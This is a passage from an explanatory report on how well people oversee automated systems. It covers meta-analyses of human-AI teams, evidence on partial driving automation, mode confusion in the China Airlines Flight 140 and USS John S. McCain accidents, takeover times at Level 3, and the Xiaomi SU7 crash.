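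This is bad news for human checking as AI improves. The person had the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. The AI in these experiments was much weaker than current models, so more tasks have probably come to resemble the hotel reviews. This extrapolation applies to tasks where people do worse than the AI on average, and even then a person may know something about a particular case that the AI does not.

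The type of task also mattered. The combination did 0.27 worse than its better member when people chose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 better when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, as only 34 comparisons involved creating something, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in, which a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI both made the whole decision.

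Only three experiments divided a task into parts and assigned each part to the person or the AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a large loss to a large gain. This uncertainty matters for the wider debate because supporters of a clear allocation of control recommend something close to this fixed division.

### Practice, feedback and pooled judgement

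The average may be poor partly because participants had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy*, reviewed how the experiments in the same 74 papers were set up. In a typical experiment, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

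With feedback, the human and machine together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.12 on average. Without feedback, they fell short by 0.17. Neither average was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was tentative. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its advice. Explanations were associated with a gain of 0.30 when there was feedback and a loss of 0.31 when there was none. This makes sense if people need to see outcomes to tell good explanations from bad ones, since an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

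Berger and colleagues call their results correlational. No experiment in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so those who received feedback may have differed in other ways. In three studies with detailed records, people did learn to follow an AI that was better than they were, if they had informative signals to learn from. This lowers f, because people stop overruling correct advice. The pair can then do better than the AI alone, if people still correct more errors than they add. If they learn to follow the AI every time, c falls to zero as well, and the pair only matches the AI.

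Feedback also helps people less when the machine is very reliable. If a machine errs once in 10,000 cases, only about one participant in 330 would see an error in a session of 30 cases. The rest could learn that the machine is reliable, but not how it fails.

People and AI seem to do better when they work separately and somebody combines their answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems for over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were significantly more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone. Adding one AI model to a group of people helped, and so did adding people to a group of AI models, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes.

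Combining judgments improves accuracy when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80 per cent when they always make the same errors. A person who has just read the AI's answer is no longer an independent judge, so the usual way of checking AI loses part of this benefit.

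*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* describes another success, in a game where players tried to guess a hidden word. They could see the best guess so far and a score for how close each guess came in meaning. Groups of people and AI agents outperformed groups made up only of people or only of AI agents. A bad guess doesn't matter much in this game because the next player builds on the best one, so the f in the formula does almost no harm. This may help explain why combinations did better at creative work than at decisions.

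Neither result carries over easily to cars or control rooms. Pooling requires several separate answers and time to combine them. When a driver and a lane-keeping system steer to opposite sides of an obstacle, there is no way to pool their choices, and a steering mistake by either one still affects the car's path. The newer studies therefore show that people can still add something to AI, but they don't show that one person supervising a stronger machine improves its decisions.

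### Partial automation on the road

Cars should offer the best test, since millions of people have driven with partial automation. But the same cars also have automatic emergency braking, so it is easy to credit one system with the other's effect.

Automatic emergency braking reverses the roles in the formula, so the driver does the task and the machine checks. Here p is the rate at which the driver fails to brake in time, c is the chance that the machine catches the failure, and f is the rate at which the machine brakes for no reason. A machine is well suited to this job because its performance doesn't decline over the thousands of miles in which nothing happens.

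The evidence for automatic braking is good. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without collision warnings and automatic braking. Cars with both systems ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars with neither. A warning alone cut these crashes by roughly a quarter. This gives some support to Young and Stanton's preference for informing the driver, but in this case adding automatic braking prevented about twice as many crashes as the warning alone.

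There is no comparable evidence for partial automation. In 2024, the Institute and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses insurance claims, studied Nissan and BMW models and found little sign that partial automation prevented more crashes than the cars' crash-avoidance features already did. The Institute's president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to a convenience such as heated seats.

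Finding no benefit is different from finding harm, and insurance claims data could miss either. Insurers know which features a car has but generally not whether the driver had them switched on. Suppose people use partial automation mainly on motorways, where 10 per cent of their crashes happen. If the system prevented a fifth of those crashes, or caused a fifth more, their total crashes would change by only 2 per cent. A change that small is hard to separate from differences between the people who buy the feature and those who don't.

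Crash rates per mile have the opposite weakness, because they can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose people driving unaided have one crash per million miles on motorways and four on city streets, and drive equally far on each. Their overall rate is 2.5. A system used only on motorways, with a rate of 1.5, would appear 40 per cent safer than unaided driving, although its crash rate is 50 per cent higher than that of unaided drivers on the same roads. A fair comparison has to match the type of road, the weather, the age of the car and the driver, and few outsiders have the data to do that.

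Studies of drivers' behaviour don't answer this question. Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe mixed earlier findings in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some studies reported that drivers looked away from the road much more when partial automation was on, while others did not. Some found an unsuitable level of mental workload, and others found about the same level as in manual driving. Even a clear increase in glances away from the road would not show whether the car and driver crash more often, since the car may be steering better than the driver would.

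On this evidence, carmakers have no good grounds for selling Level 2 systems as a safety feature, but Young and Stanton also cannot show that drivers would be safer without them.

### A fair test

A conclusive study would test the person alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same cases, including the rare ones in which the machine fails. Vaccaro's experiments tested all three, but their machines often failed many times in a session. The experiments on automation failure included a breakdown, but most did not test the machine alone. Crash records describe real failures, but researchers cannot replay them with somebody else in charge.

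The main obstacle to testing this is the number of cases needed. Researchers would need roughly 780,000 decisions each from a human-machine pair and a machine alone to detect reliably that the pair makes 1.5 errors per 10,000 decisions and the machine makes one. Using the same cases for both would reduce this to about 470,000. No laboratory can put people through that many. If researchers make failures more frequent to save time, they also make the participants more watchful.

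It would be easier to estimate c and f separately. Companies that run automated systems could estimate f from their records by checking how often the machine had been right in a large sample of cases where staff overruled it. To estimate c, researchers could give each of 200 experienced operators a single planted failure, without warning, after a long stretch of normal running. If half of them caught it, the true figure would probably lie between 43 and 57 per cent. Each operator could take part only once, because anyone who has just seen the machine fail will be watching for another failure.

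## Do operators know who is doing what?

The case for marked handovers assumes that good displays and training can keep operators clear about who is doing what. Two accident investigations show in detail how trained crews lost track of their controls, and a smaller body of research covers ordinary drivers.

### How mode confusion arises

Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives a household example. Someone presses the power button on a universal remote control to start the DVD player, but the remote is still in television mode, so the television goes off. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in *Behind Human Error*, attributes such a mistake to the person and the device together. The person has lost track of the mode, and the device has a button that does different things in different modes. Designers can therefore help people keep track of the mode, or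 they can make the button always do the same thing.

The remote is a mild case because it changes mode only when somebody presses a button, so its owner could work out the mode by remembering the last press. An automated system may also change mode by itself, for instance when an aircraft reaches a chosen altitude or a car's camera loses the lane markings, and then remembering the last press isn't enough. The number of possible states also grows quickly with the number of functions. Five functions that can each be on or off give 32 combinations, though designers may rule some out.

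An operator who misses an automatic change may do nothing, because they don't know they now need to act. The resulting control gap can stay hidden until the task needs attention, whereas the owner of the remote does the wrong thing and sees the result at once.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University studied these problems in airliners with computerised cockpits. One chapter of their report for NASA is titled "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" (Sarter and Woods, 1993). They argued that designers were adding modes without helping pilots keep track of them, and that more capable and independent machines were creating new kinds of mode error.

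Weak feedback makes this worse. In *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021) cite research that found the number of modes in modern aircraft had grown to 20 while their display had hardly changed. The display typically shows a code of three or four letters, and pilots have to remember what each one means for the flight.

### China Airlines Flight 140

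On the evening of 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300 from Taipei was coming in to land at Nagoya in Japan. The first officer was flying by hand while the captain supervised. At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever, which starts a go-around, the manoeuvre for abandoning a landing and climbing away. A hundred seconds later the aircraft hit the ground, and 264 of the 271 people on board died. The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs what the crew and the automation did in that time:

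| Seconds after the lever | The crew | The automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first officer triggers the go lever by mistake | Thrust rises, and the flight guidance changes to go-around mode |
| 13 | One of the pilots switches on both autopilots | The autopilots start in go-around mode |
| 13–31 | The first officer pushes the nose down | The autopilot tilts the tailplane almost to its nose-up limit |
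| 44 | The first officer switches the autopilots off and keeps pushing | The tailplane stays where it is |
| 52 | The crew continue the approach | A protection against stalling adds thrust, which raises the nose |
| 58 | The captain takes over and pushes the control wheel fully forward | |
| 66 | The captain gives up the landing and applies full thrust | |
| 80 | The aircraft climbs steeply and stalls | A stall warning sounds |

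This was a control conflict. Pushing the control wheel moves the elevators, which are hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane. The whole tailplane can also tilt, and a degree of tilt has a much stronger effect than a degree of elevator movement because the tailplane is about three times as large. In go-around mode, a pilot who pushed hard enough took control of the elevators from the autopilot, but the autopilot still controlled the tailplane and kept tilting it to make the aircraft climb. The two inputs cancelled out for a while, until the tailplane's effect became stronger.

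In most other modes, the same push would have disconnected the autopilot, because this aircraft already had a modification that disconnected it when a pilot pushed with a force of more than 15 kilograms. The modification did not work in go-around mode. The captain had flown Boeing 747s, and the commission thought he may have expected to overpower the autopilot by hand. The first officer also pressed the electric trim switch three times. The switch normally tilts the tailplane, but it had no effect while the autopilots were on.

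The mode display was working, and the captain had read it. Twice after the autopilots came on, he told the first officer that the aircraft was in go-around mode. But the crew failed to leave that mode. Selecting landing mode was not enough, because a pilot first had to choose both a new vertical mode and a new horizontal one. Nobody had announced switching on the autopilots, and the commission could not establish who did or whether the captain knew they were on. A pilot can know the name of a mode without knowing what it does to the controls, or even whether an autopilot is flying.

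The crew had few signs that the tailplane was moving. An indicator and two striped wheels on the console between the pilots showed its position, but these were not always in view and the cockpit was dark. Airbus had designed a sound that played whenever the tailplane moved. After the British regulator asked for less of this noise during automatic landings, Airbus removed it completely whenever an autopilot was in command. The commission thought a continuous warning would have made the crew suspect that something was wrong.

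Crews and automation had made opposing control inputs in three earlier incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993, Airbus offered a further modification that would let pilots disconnect the autopilot with a firm push in go-around mode as well, above 400 feet. Airbus recommended the change but did not make it mandatory. China Airlines planned to make it whenever a flight computer needed repair, but none did before the crash. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed the missing modification among twelve causes, which also included poor coordination between the pilots and the captain's delay in taking over.

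### USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the American destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore after its crew thought they had lost steering. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, reports that the ship could be steered from five stations. At 04:36, the captain ordered a change to backup manual mode, which let any station take control of the steering or the propellers without permission or acknowledgement from the station that had it. According to Naval Technology, the crew used this mode because it gave them more intuitive control of the ship.

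The helmsman was both steering and setting the speed. Shortly before 05:20, the captain saw that he was struggling to do both and ordered a second station, the lee helm, to take over the propellers. While the crew were transferring control of the propellers, one of them accidentally transferred control of the steering as well. At about 05:21, the helmsman reported that he could not steer. He had been holding the rudder to the right against a current, and without that correction the ship began to turn left. The tanker was less than 0.3 nautical miles (about 550 metres) away on that side.

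The crew's efforts to recover made things worse. The captain ordered a lower speed, but the throttles for the two propellers were not linked, and the lee helmsman slowed only the left one, which sharpened the left turn. The crew moved the steering to an emergency station in the stern, back to the helm and then to the stern again. Including the original mistaken transfer, the steering changed stations at least four times in about three minutes. While the stern station had control, the rudder also briefly turned the wrong way. Just before 05:24, the tanker struck the destroyer's left side, killing ten sailors and injuring 48.

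The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) that the steering had worked the whole time. Nobody pressed an override button on the bridge that, according to the board's findings as reprinted in PassageMaker, would have restored control and probably prevented the collision.

This was a control gap between two people's stations rather than between a person and an automatic pilot. The helmsman believed that nobody could steer, while the person at the station that could steer was not correcting the turn. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* attributes the turn to confusion about "who had control of what".

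Neither accident involved modern AI. The Airbus had a conventional autopilot, and the destroyer's consoles sent the crew's commands to the rudder and propellers without choosing a course. So people can be confused about who has control even when the machine is not intelligent. Accident reports can't show how common this confusion is, because investigators rarely study cases where the crew sorts it out in time.

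### What drivers believe

In *Who's in charge?* (2020), Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues studied 20 drivers on public roads around San Francisco. Each drove for about 90 minutes in a modified Volvo with two automated systems. One was Level 2. The other appeared to be a Level 4 system that worked only in dense traffic, but a test driver hidden in the back seat was really driving.

Before the drive, the researchers explained both systems and the driver's responsibility in each, in writing and aloud. The car also clearly marked the switch to the Level 4 system. After the driver held down a button on the steering wheel to start it, the instrument display changed, the wheel locked, and the central screen offered apps such as YouTube. Yet in interviews after the drive, only two of the 20 drivers correctly described their responsibility in both systems.

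Most of the errors were in the safer direction. Most participants felt responsible in both modes, and ten said that sitting in the driver's seat made them feel responsible even at Level 4. Someone who watches the road unnecessarily loses the benefit of the system but is unlikely to crash because of it. The dangerous mistake is to feel relieved of responsibility at Level 2. Some participants said the car steered so well that they thought they did not need to intervene, but the published counts include only two mentions of reasons for feeling less responsible at Level 2.

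The steering support itself caused some of this uncertainty. Many participants felt they were sharing control with the car, and some felt they were competing with it. A few took the force on the wheel as a sign that the car wanted control and that they could disengage. This is a problem for supporters of shared control, who rely on such forces to keep the driver involved.

With 20 participants, the true share of drivers who would get both answers right could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 32 per cent. All the participants were new to the car, and experience might help. The interviews also asked about responsibility, which is not quite the same as knowing which system is on. A driver may know that the car is steering and still believe, for legal or moral reasons, that the driver is responsible for the result.

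Novakazi and colleagues cite two other road studies that suggest confusion about the mode itself. In a six-month trial of a Tesla Model S, published in 2017, Endsley recorded several cases in which the car changed mode without clear feedback, confusing the driver. A 2020 study by Wilson and colleagues found that reminders to hold the wheel were not enough to keep Level 2 drivers engaged, because other features of the car gave them the impression that they could stop paying attention. Neither study gives an error rate that designers could use to compare cars.

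### Fewer modes and clearer displays

The surest remedy is to remove a mode, because operators can no longer confuse it with another. Regulation 157 similarly forbids a car to drop from Level 3 into a lesser mode after a takeover. Some researchers in the review by Dönmez Özkan and colleagues also recommend fewer modes in cars. Removing modes makes a machine less flexible. According to Aviation Today, some owners of universal remotes have gone back to a separate remote for each device and put up with the clutter.

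Designers can also keep the modes but make an important input work the same way in all of them. After the Nagoya crash, the authorities made the Airbus modification compulsory, so that a hard push on the control wheel would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode too. The NTSB wanted the push to work at any altitude and in any mode. A pilot who grabs the wheel in alarm would then get control without first working out the mode. But disconnecting the autopilot is also a change of mode, so the crew need a clear signal when it happens, especially if someone bumped the wheel by accident.

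If several modes remain, a permanent display could show operators who has control. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues reviewed 103 papers on such displays, 42 of them about cars, 45 about aircraft and 16 about robots. They found that existing displays were often too simple to show everything a system could do. The papers also used different names for the modes. Adding more information is risky because cockpits are already crowded and another indicator may overload the operator.

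A display can also mislead. On the type of Airbus that crashed at Nagoya, the words "GO AROUND" disappeared when a pilot chose a new vertical mode during a go-around, but part of the go-around function stayed active until the pilot also chose a new horizontal mode. The flight manual did not explain this. The captain at Nagoya knew the name of the system and still did not know what to do, so showing a driver "you must brake" would probably help more than showing the name of a system.

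Sound and touch can reach people who are looking elsewhere, but the results in the review are mixed. Pilots disliked sound as the main source of information, and cockpit noise can drown it out. Vibrations and forces worked in some studies but annoyed people when they were imprecise. In one driving study, feedback through the steering wheel worsened drivers' responses. In another, a sound combined with a symbol on the instrument panel still did not convey the mode well enough. But in Novakazi's study, many drivers noticed the icon for holding the wheel only when a warning chimed. Sound therefore seems most useful for a rare event that needs a response. The Airbus tailplane warning also sounded during normal landings, so Airbus silenced it, even in the abnormal case.

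Physical controls give continuous feedback without adding an alarm. Two levers side by side show at a glance, or by touch, whether both propellers have the same setting. The McCain's touch screen did not give the lee helmsman this feedback. The NTSB, quoted by Task & Purpose, concluded that the screen's design made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy has since been returning its destroyers to physical throttles, according to the title of a gCaptain forum discussion, *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls*.

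### Training

The US Navy found that nobody on the McCain's bridge, including the captain, had proper training in using the console when the steering failed. Several sailors were on loan from another ship with a different steering system. The manuals would not have helped much either. Reporters who built a model of the controls for ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* found that the Navy's manual did not fully explain how to split steering and thrust between two stations in backup mode.

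Better training would not necessarily be enough. The Nagoya commission wanted more training, particularly on functions that pilots rarely use, but also wrote that routine training has limits because people think less flexibly under stress. It therefore also asked the French authorities to review the design of the automation. In Novakazi's study, misunderstanding was widespread among drivers despite the explanations.

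### Confirming a transfer

The pilots' spoken exchange of control would protect against the McCain's mistake. The destroyer's computer-assisted mode had an electronic equivalent that prevented one station from taking over the steering by accident, but backup manual mode removed this safeguard. The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency.

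The exception is necessary because nobody at a burning station can acknowledge a transfer, and someone elsewhere must be able to take the steering at once. But a ship can allow this and still sound a signal at both stations, so that the previous helmsman learns where the steering has gone. The McCain's helmsman could then have asked for it back, and the crew would not have spent three minutes treating the transfer as a steering failure.

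Confirmation would also have helped at Nagoya, where nobody announced that the autopilots were on. The commission recommended standard callouts and asked the airline to have both pilots confirm each mode change. These recommendations are sensible, but the commission based them on its reconstruction of the accident and did not compare crews who confirm mode changes with crews who don't.

Even a clear transfer of control may leave out what the new controller most needs to know. The captain at Nagoya told the first officer that he was taking over, so both knew who was flying. But the captain did not know that the tailplane was at its nose-up limit. A good handover therefore has to convey the machine's state as well as transfer control. For example, a car could alert the driver that it is braking for roadworks and that the driver must steer left.

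### Asking at random moments

Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found no direct way to measure whether people know the current mode. Questionnaires after a drive depend on memory, and eye-tracking shows whether somebody looked at a display but not whether they took it in. Most of the studies they reviewed took place in simulators or laboratories. The only long-term one in natural conditions was the six-month Tesla trial.

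A better test would be to ask operators at random moments who is doing each part of the task, then compare their answers with the system's log. Researchers would need to count how often operators wrongly name the machine separately from how often they wrongly name themselves. If a car steers itself for 90 per cent of a journey, a driver who always answers "the car" is right 90 per cent of the time, but wrong whenever the driver is supposed to be steering.

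The same imbalance means the test needs many questions. Out of 1,000 random questions on such a journey, only about 100 would come while the driver was in charge. If the driver wrongly said the car was in charge in five of those, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent. Estimating it to within one percentage point either way would take about 1,800 answers from periods of manual control, which means about 18,000 random questions. Researchers could use fewer if they asked more often just after a change of mode, when mistakes are most likely, and corrected for the uneven sampling in their analysis.

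The questions should cover speed as well as steering. Drivers soon notice that nobody is steering, because the car drifts, but they may find out that nobody is going to brake only when the car ahead slows down. Researchers could also ask drivers what they expect to happen next, since the Nagoya captain could have named the mode correctly and still failed that question. In shared control, "Who is steering?" has no single right answer, so researchers could instead ask what would happen if the driver let go of the wheel.

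Asking drivers what the automation is doing may prompt them to check the display. In a simulator, researchers can prevent this by blanking the screens before each question. On the road, they could ask aloud, only a few times per journey, and use a camera to see whether the driver looked before answering.

Randomly assigning drivers to different displays and handover procedures would then show which remedies work. If a good display brought dangerous mistakes close to zero, the case for marked handovers would be much stronger. Carmakers would have a good reason to sell cars with fewer modes if experienced drivers kept making dangerous mistakes with every display.

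## Can people take control back in time, and well enough?

The captain at Nagoya took control openly, but he had only 42 seconds left and understood too little of what the aircraft was doing to use them. The case for traded control depends on people taking over both quickly enough and well enough, but researchers have measured speed far more often than quality.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose the driver of a Level 3 car is reading a message on a phone when the car asks them to take over because of roadworks. The driver has to:

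1. notice the request
2. look up at the road
3. understand the situation, including what nearby traffic is doing
4. put down the phone and get hands and feet to the controls
5. decide whether to brake, steer or do both
6. start doing it
7. stabilise the car, which means getting past the hazard and settling back into steady driving.

Some of these steps overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still looking around. The slowest step may simply be moving the arms back to the wheel. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which this took drivers longer than perceiving the request and working out what it meant.

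Takeover time usually runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, which is step 6. Many researchers end the measurement when the driver has turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way. This measure leaves out step 7 and can't show whether steps 3 and 5 happened. A driver who brakes hard in alarm gets a shorter time than one who checks the mirror first.

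Takeover quality covers aspects of a takeover other than time, such as how violently the driver braked or swerved and how close the car came to hitting something. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and counted 38 different indicators of how a takeover turned out. Researchers have not agreed on a standard set, so their results on quality are much harder to combine than their results on time.

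### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues analyzed 129 experiments in which a total of 4,556 participants switched from automated driving at Level 2 or above back to manual driving. The experiments gave 520 average takeover times, one for each set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

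Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which is the best guide to causes. They also looked for correlations across all the experiments, and then built a statistical model that combined both kinds of information. The model's baseline is an urgent takeover at Level 3 or above. The driver is looking at something on a fixed screen, hears an alert and has no other traffic to worry about. Each of the other rows changes one thing:

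| Situation | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| Vibration added to the sound | 1.80 s |
| Other road users to take into account | 2.58 s |
| No sound in the alert | 2.66 s |
| Phone or other device in the hand | 2.71 s |
| Moderate urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

Urgency had the biggest effect on takeover time. In direct comparisons, drivers with a longer time budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast people can respond from how fast they want to. Drivers who are not under pressure check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over. A long average takeover time may therefore be a sign of careful driving, and Zhang and colleagues advise designers against treating a short one as a goal.

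Holding a device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time in direct comparisons, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29. This is a problem for Regulation 157, which cannot stop a film playing on the driver's phone. Drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster when they could hear or feel the alert than when it was purely visual, though only a handful of experiments tested this. Age had no clear effect on takeover time.

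Drivers also took over about a second faster the second time than the first. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through several conditions, so the averages include many takeovers by people who had just practised. A driver who has to take over once a month will usually be more like a first-timer.

The average takeover times also make drivers look better than they were, because they leave out drivers who never responded. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, where researchers can stage dangers that they could not create on a real road, as Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*. People in a simulator know that they cannot be hurt, which may make them slower to respond.

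Takeover times from real cars look better, but they presumably come from test drivers who were watching the road. Liang and colleagues cite an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. These times are a poor guide to how quickly someone who has been reading for half an hour could take over.

### Fast takeovers and good ones

Drivers who take back control quickly often do it badly. Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis combined 51 studies in a meta-regression, which estimates how results vary with the conditions of each study. According to NRSO, a road safety observatory in Athens, they found that shorter takeover times went with harsher braking and swerving, more wandering in the lane, and moderately higher crash rates. The quick response may not be the cause, because an emergency makes people respond quickly and also makes them more likely to crash. But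 some drivers do seem to save time by acting before they have worked out what to do.

In their meta-regression, Sekadakis and Yannis found that drivers took over faster in heavier traffic, perhaps because it made them more alert. But Zhang and colleagues found in the older analysis that drivers were slower when they had to take other road users into account. Both could be right if traffic makes drivers quicker to respond but gives them more to check. Even so, a designer could not safely assume that traffic will speed up or slow down a takeover.

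Drivers take longer to stabilise their driving than to take over. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, used data from two experiments on simulated city roads, in which drivers took over four times per scenario. After a takeover, drivers' steering and speed took eight to ten seconds to settle. Their heart rate and skin conductance, which are signs of stress, took longer to recover.

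Other measures give longer times. In three experiments that Gruden and colleagues cite, drivers said "stable" when they felt fully in control of the car, which took them 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds on average. In another, for over five minutes, about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane.

The time budgets in the studies that Gruden and colleagues reviewed averaged six seconds. A driver who takes over after three seconds and needs another eight to settle will therefore still be unsteady on reaching the hazard. Such a driver may manage to stop behind a queue of cars, but is much less likely to manage a swerve between two lanes of traffic.

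### How much warning to give

Experiments often give distracted drivers seven seconds to take back control. In one of the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed, drivers given seven seconds were still poorly aware of the situation around them. Across the studies tabulated in the review, researchers recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds.

These recommendations are less informative than they look, because in eight of the eleven studies in that table, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Finding that seven seconds works better than four does not show that seven is enough. One experiment tested a wider range of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds. Average takeover times rose from 2.07 seconds to 3.47 at the 11-second budget, then fell to 3.08 at 15. So drivers given 15 seconds did not take much longer to start, and had nearly 12 seconds left to deal with the problem.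 The researchers recommended 15 seconds, which was also the longest budget they tested.

Liang and colleagues want cars to adjust the warning to the driver:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left for handling the hazard after the driver has taken over. Subtracting takeover times from the recommended budgets gives an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. On these figures, most of the budget should be reserved for what the driver does after first touching the controls. Because the buffer is calculated from the recommended budgets, it has the same weakness they do, and six seconds may be too low.

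Too much warning time can also cause trouble. A driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore expect outcomes to improve as warning time increases and then get worse, but nobody has measured the turning point.

When a hazard is unexpected, a car cannot freely set how much time the driver gets to take over. For a fallen load, that time depends on how far away the sensors can detect it and how fast the car is going. A car that detects a phone in the driver's hand could still gain time by slowing down before anything goes wrong, since halving the speed doubles the time available over the same distance.

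### The slowest takeovers

An average takeover time does not show how many drivers will take over too late. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow a log-normal distribution, in which most times are fairly short, with a long tail of much longer ones. This distribution is illustrative, but its general shape is realistic, since studies usually find a long tail of slow drivers.

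In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the times form an ordinary bell curve. Its variance and mean are:

σ² = ln(1 + 1.5²/3²) = 0.223, so σ = 0.472

μ = ln 3 − σ²/2 = 0.987

Ten seconds then lies (ln 10 − μ)/σ, or about 2.8, standard deviations above the mean of the bell curve, and 0.27 per cent of takeovers lie beyond it. The same sum gives the other rows:

| Time since the request | Distance covered at 130 km/h | Drivers who have not yet taken over |
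|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 108 m | 41% |
| 6 s | 217 m | 4.4% |
| 10 s | 361 m | 0.27% |

About 2,700 in a million takeovers would take longer than ten seconds. If the times themselves followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, fewer than two in a million would. A wider spread also makes slow takeovers more common. With the same mean but a standard deviation of 2 seconds instead of 1.5, about 11,000 in a million would take longer than ten seconds.

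Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and standard deviation of takeover time across 397 sets of conditions. Whatever slows the average driver, such as holding a phone, therefore probably delays the slowest drivers by much more. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep, and that their averages cannot show what time budget is safe.

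With any warning short enough to be practical, some drivers will not take over in time, so a Level 3 car needs a fallback that works without the driver. If the fallback succeeded in 99 per cent of the 2,700 cases, it would fail in 27.

A fallback helps drivers less when they respond promptly but badly, because their input normally ends the automation. In an earlier study by Gruden and colleagues, some drivers braked and then did nothing more to avoid a collision. Regulation 157's check on attentiveness does not solve this, because a driver can be looking at the road and still choose the wrong manoeuvre.

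### The Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China, and three people died. Roadworks had diverted traffic into the opposite carriageway. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a driver assistance system, so the driver was supposed to be watching the road. Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, gives the timeline that the company published:

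| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The system is switched on, with the car at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild alert for distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead; the car begins to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes control, turns the wheel 22 degrees to the left and presses the brake pedal to 31 per cent |
| 22:44:26 | The wheel is 1 degree to the right and the brake pedal at 38 per cent |
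| 22:44:26–28 | The car hits the barrier at an estimated 97 km/h |

The driver responded about one second after the warning, well under the average in Zhang and colleagues' study. Both inputs were far above the usual thresholds, so an experimenter would have recorded an excellent takeover time. But the impact came only two to four seconds after the warning, when the car still had about 70 per cent of its original kinetic energy.

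Braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 65 metres to stop from 116 kilometres per hour. If the impact came two seconds after the warning, the barrier was roughly 59 metres away when the warning sounded, and braking that hard from the start would have cut the impact speed to about 35 kilometres per hour. If the impact came after four seconds, the same braking would have stopped the car well short of the barrier. Neither the car nor the driver braked anywhere near hard enough. The estimate is rough because the times are rounded to the second, but it suggests that the response in those seconds mattered more than whether the car or the driver made it.

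To give a ten-second warning, the car would have had to recognise the obstacle from about 320 metres away. A driver watching the road might have seen the roadworks before the car did, and Level 2 automation relies on drivers doing so.

The figures are preliminary and come from Xiaomi. Zhu reports that the car's owner, whose fiancée died in the crash, was sceptical of the company's statement.

### China's new rules

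The Chinese ministry responsible began work on a mandatory standard for driver assistance in 2024, as the newspaper 新京报 reports in *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). The fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash came later and may have sped up the work. According to the OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025), it led regulators to finalise stricter rules.

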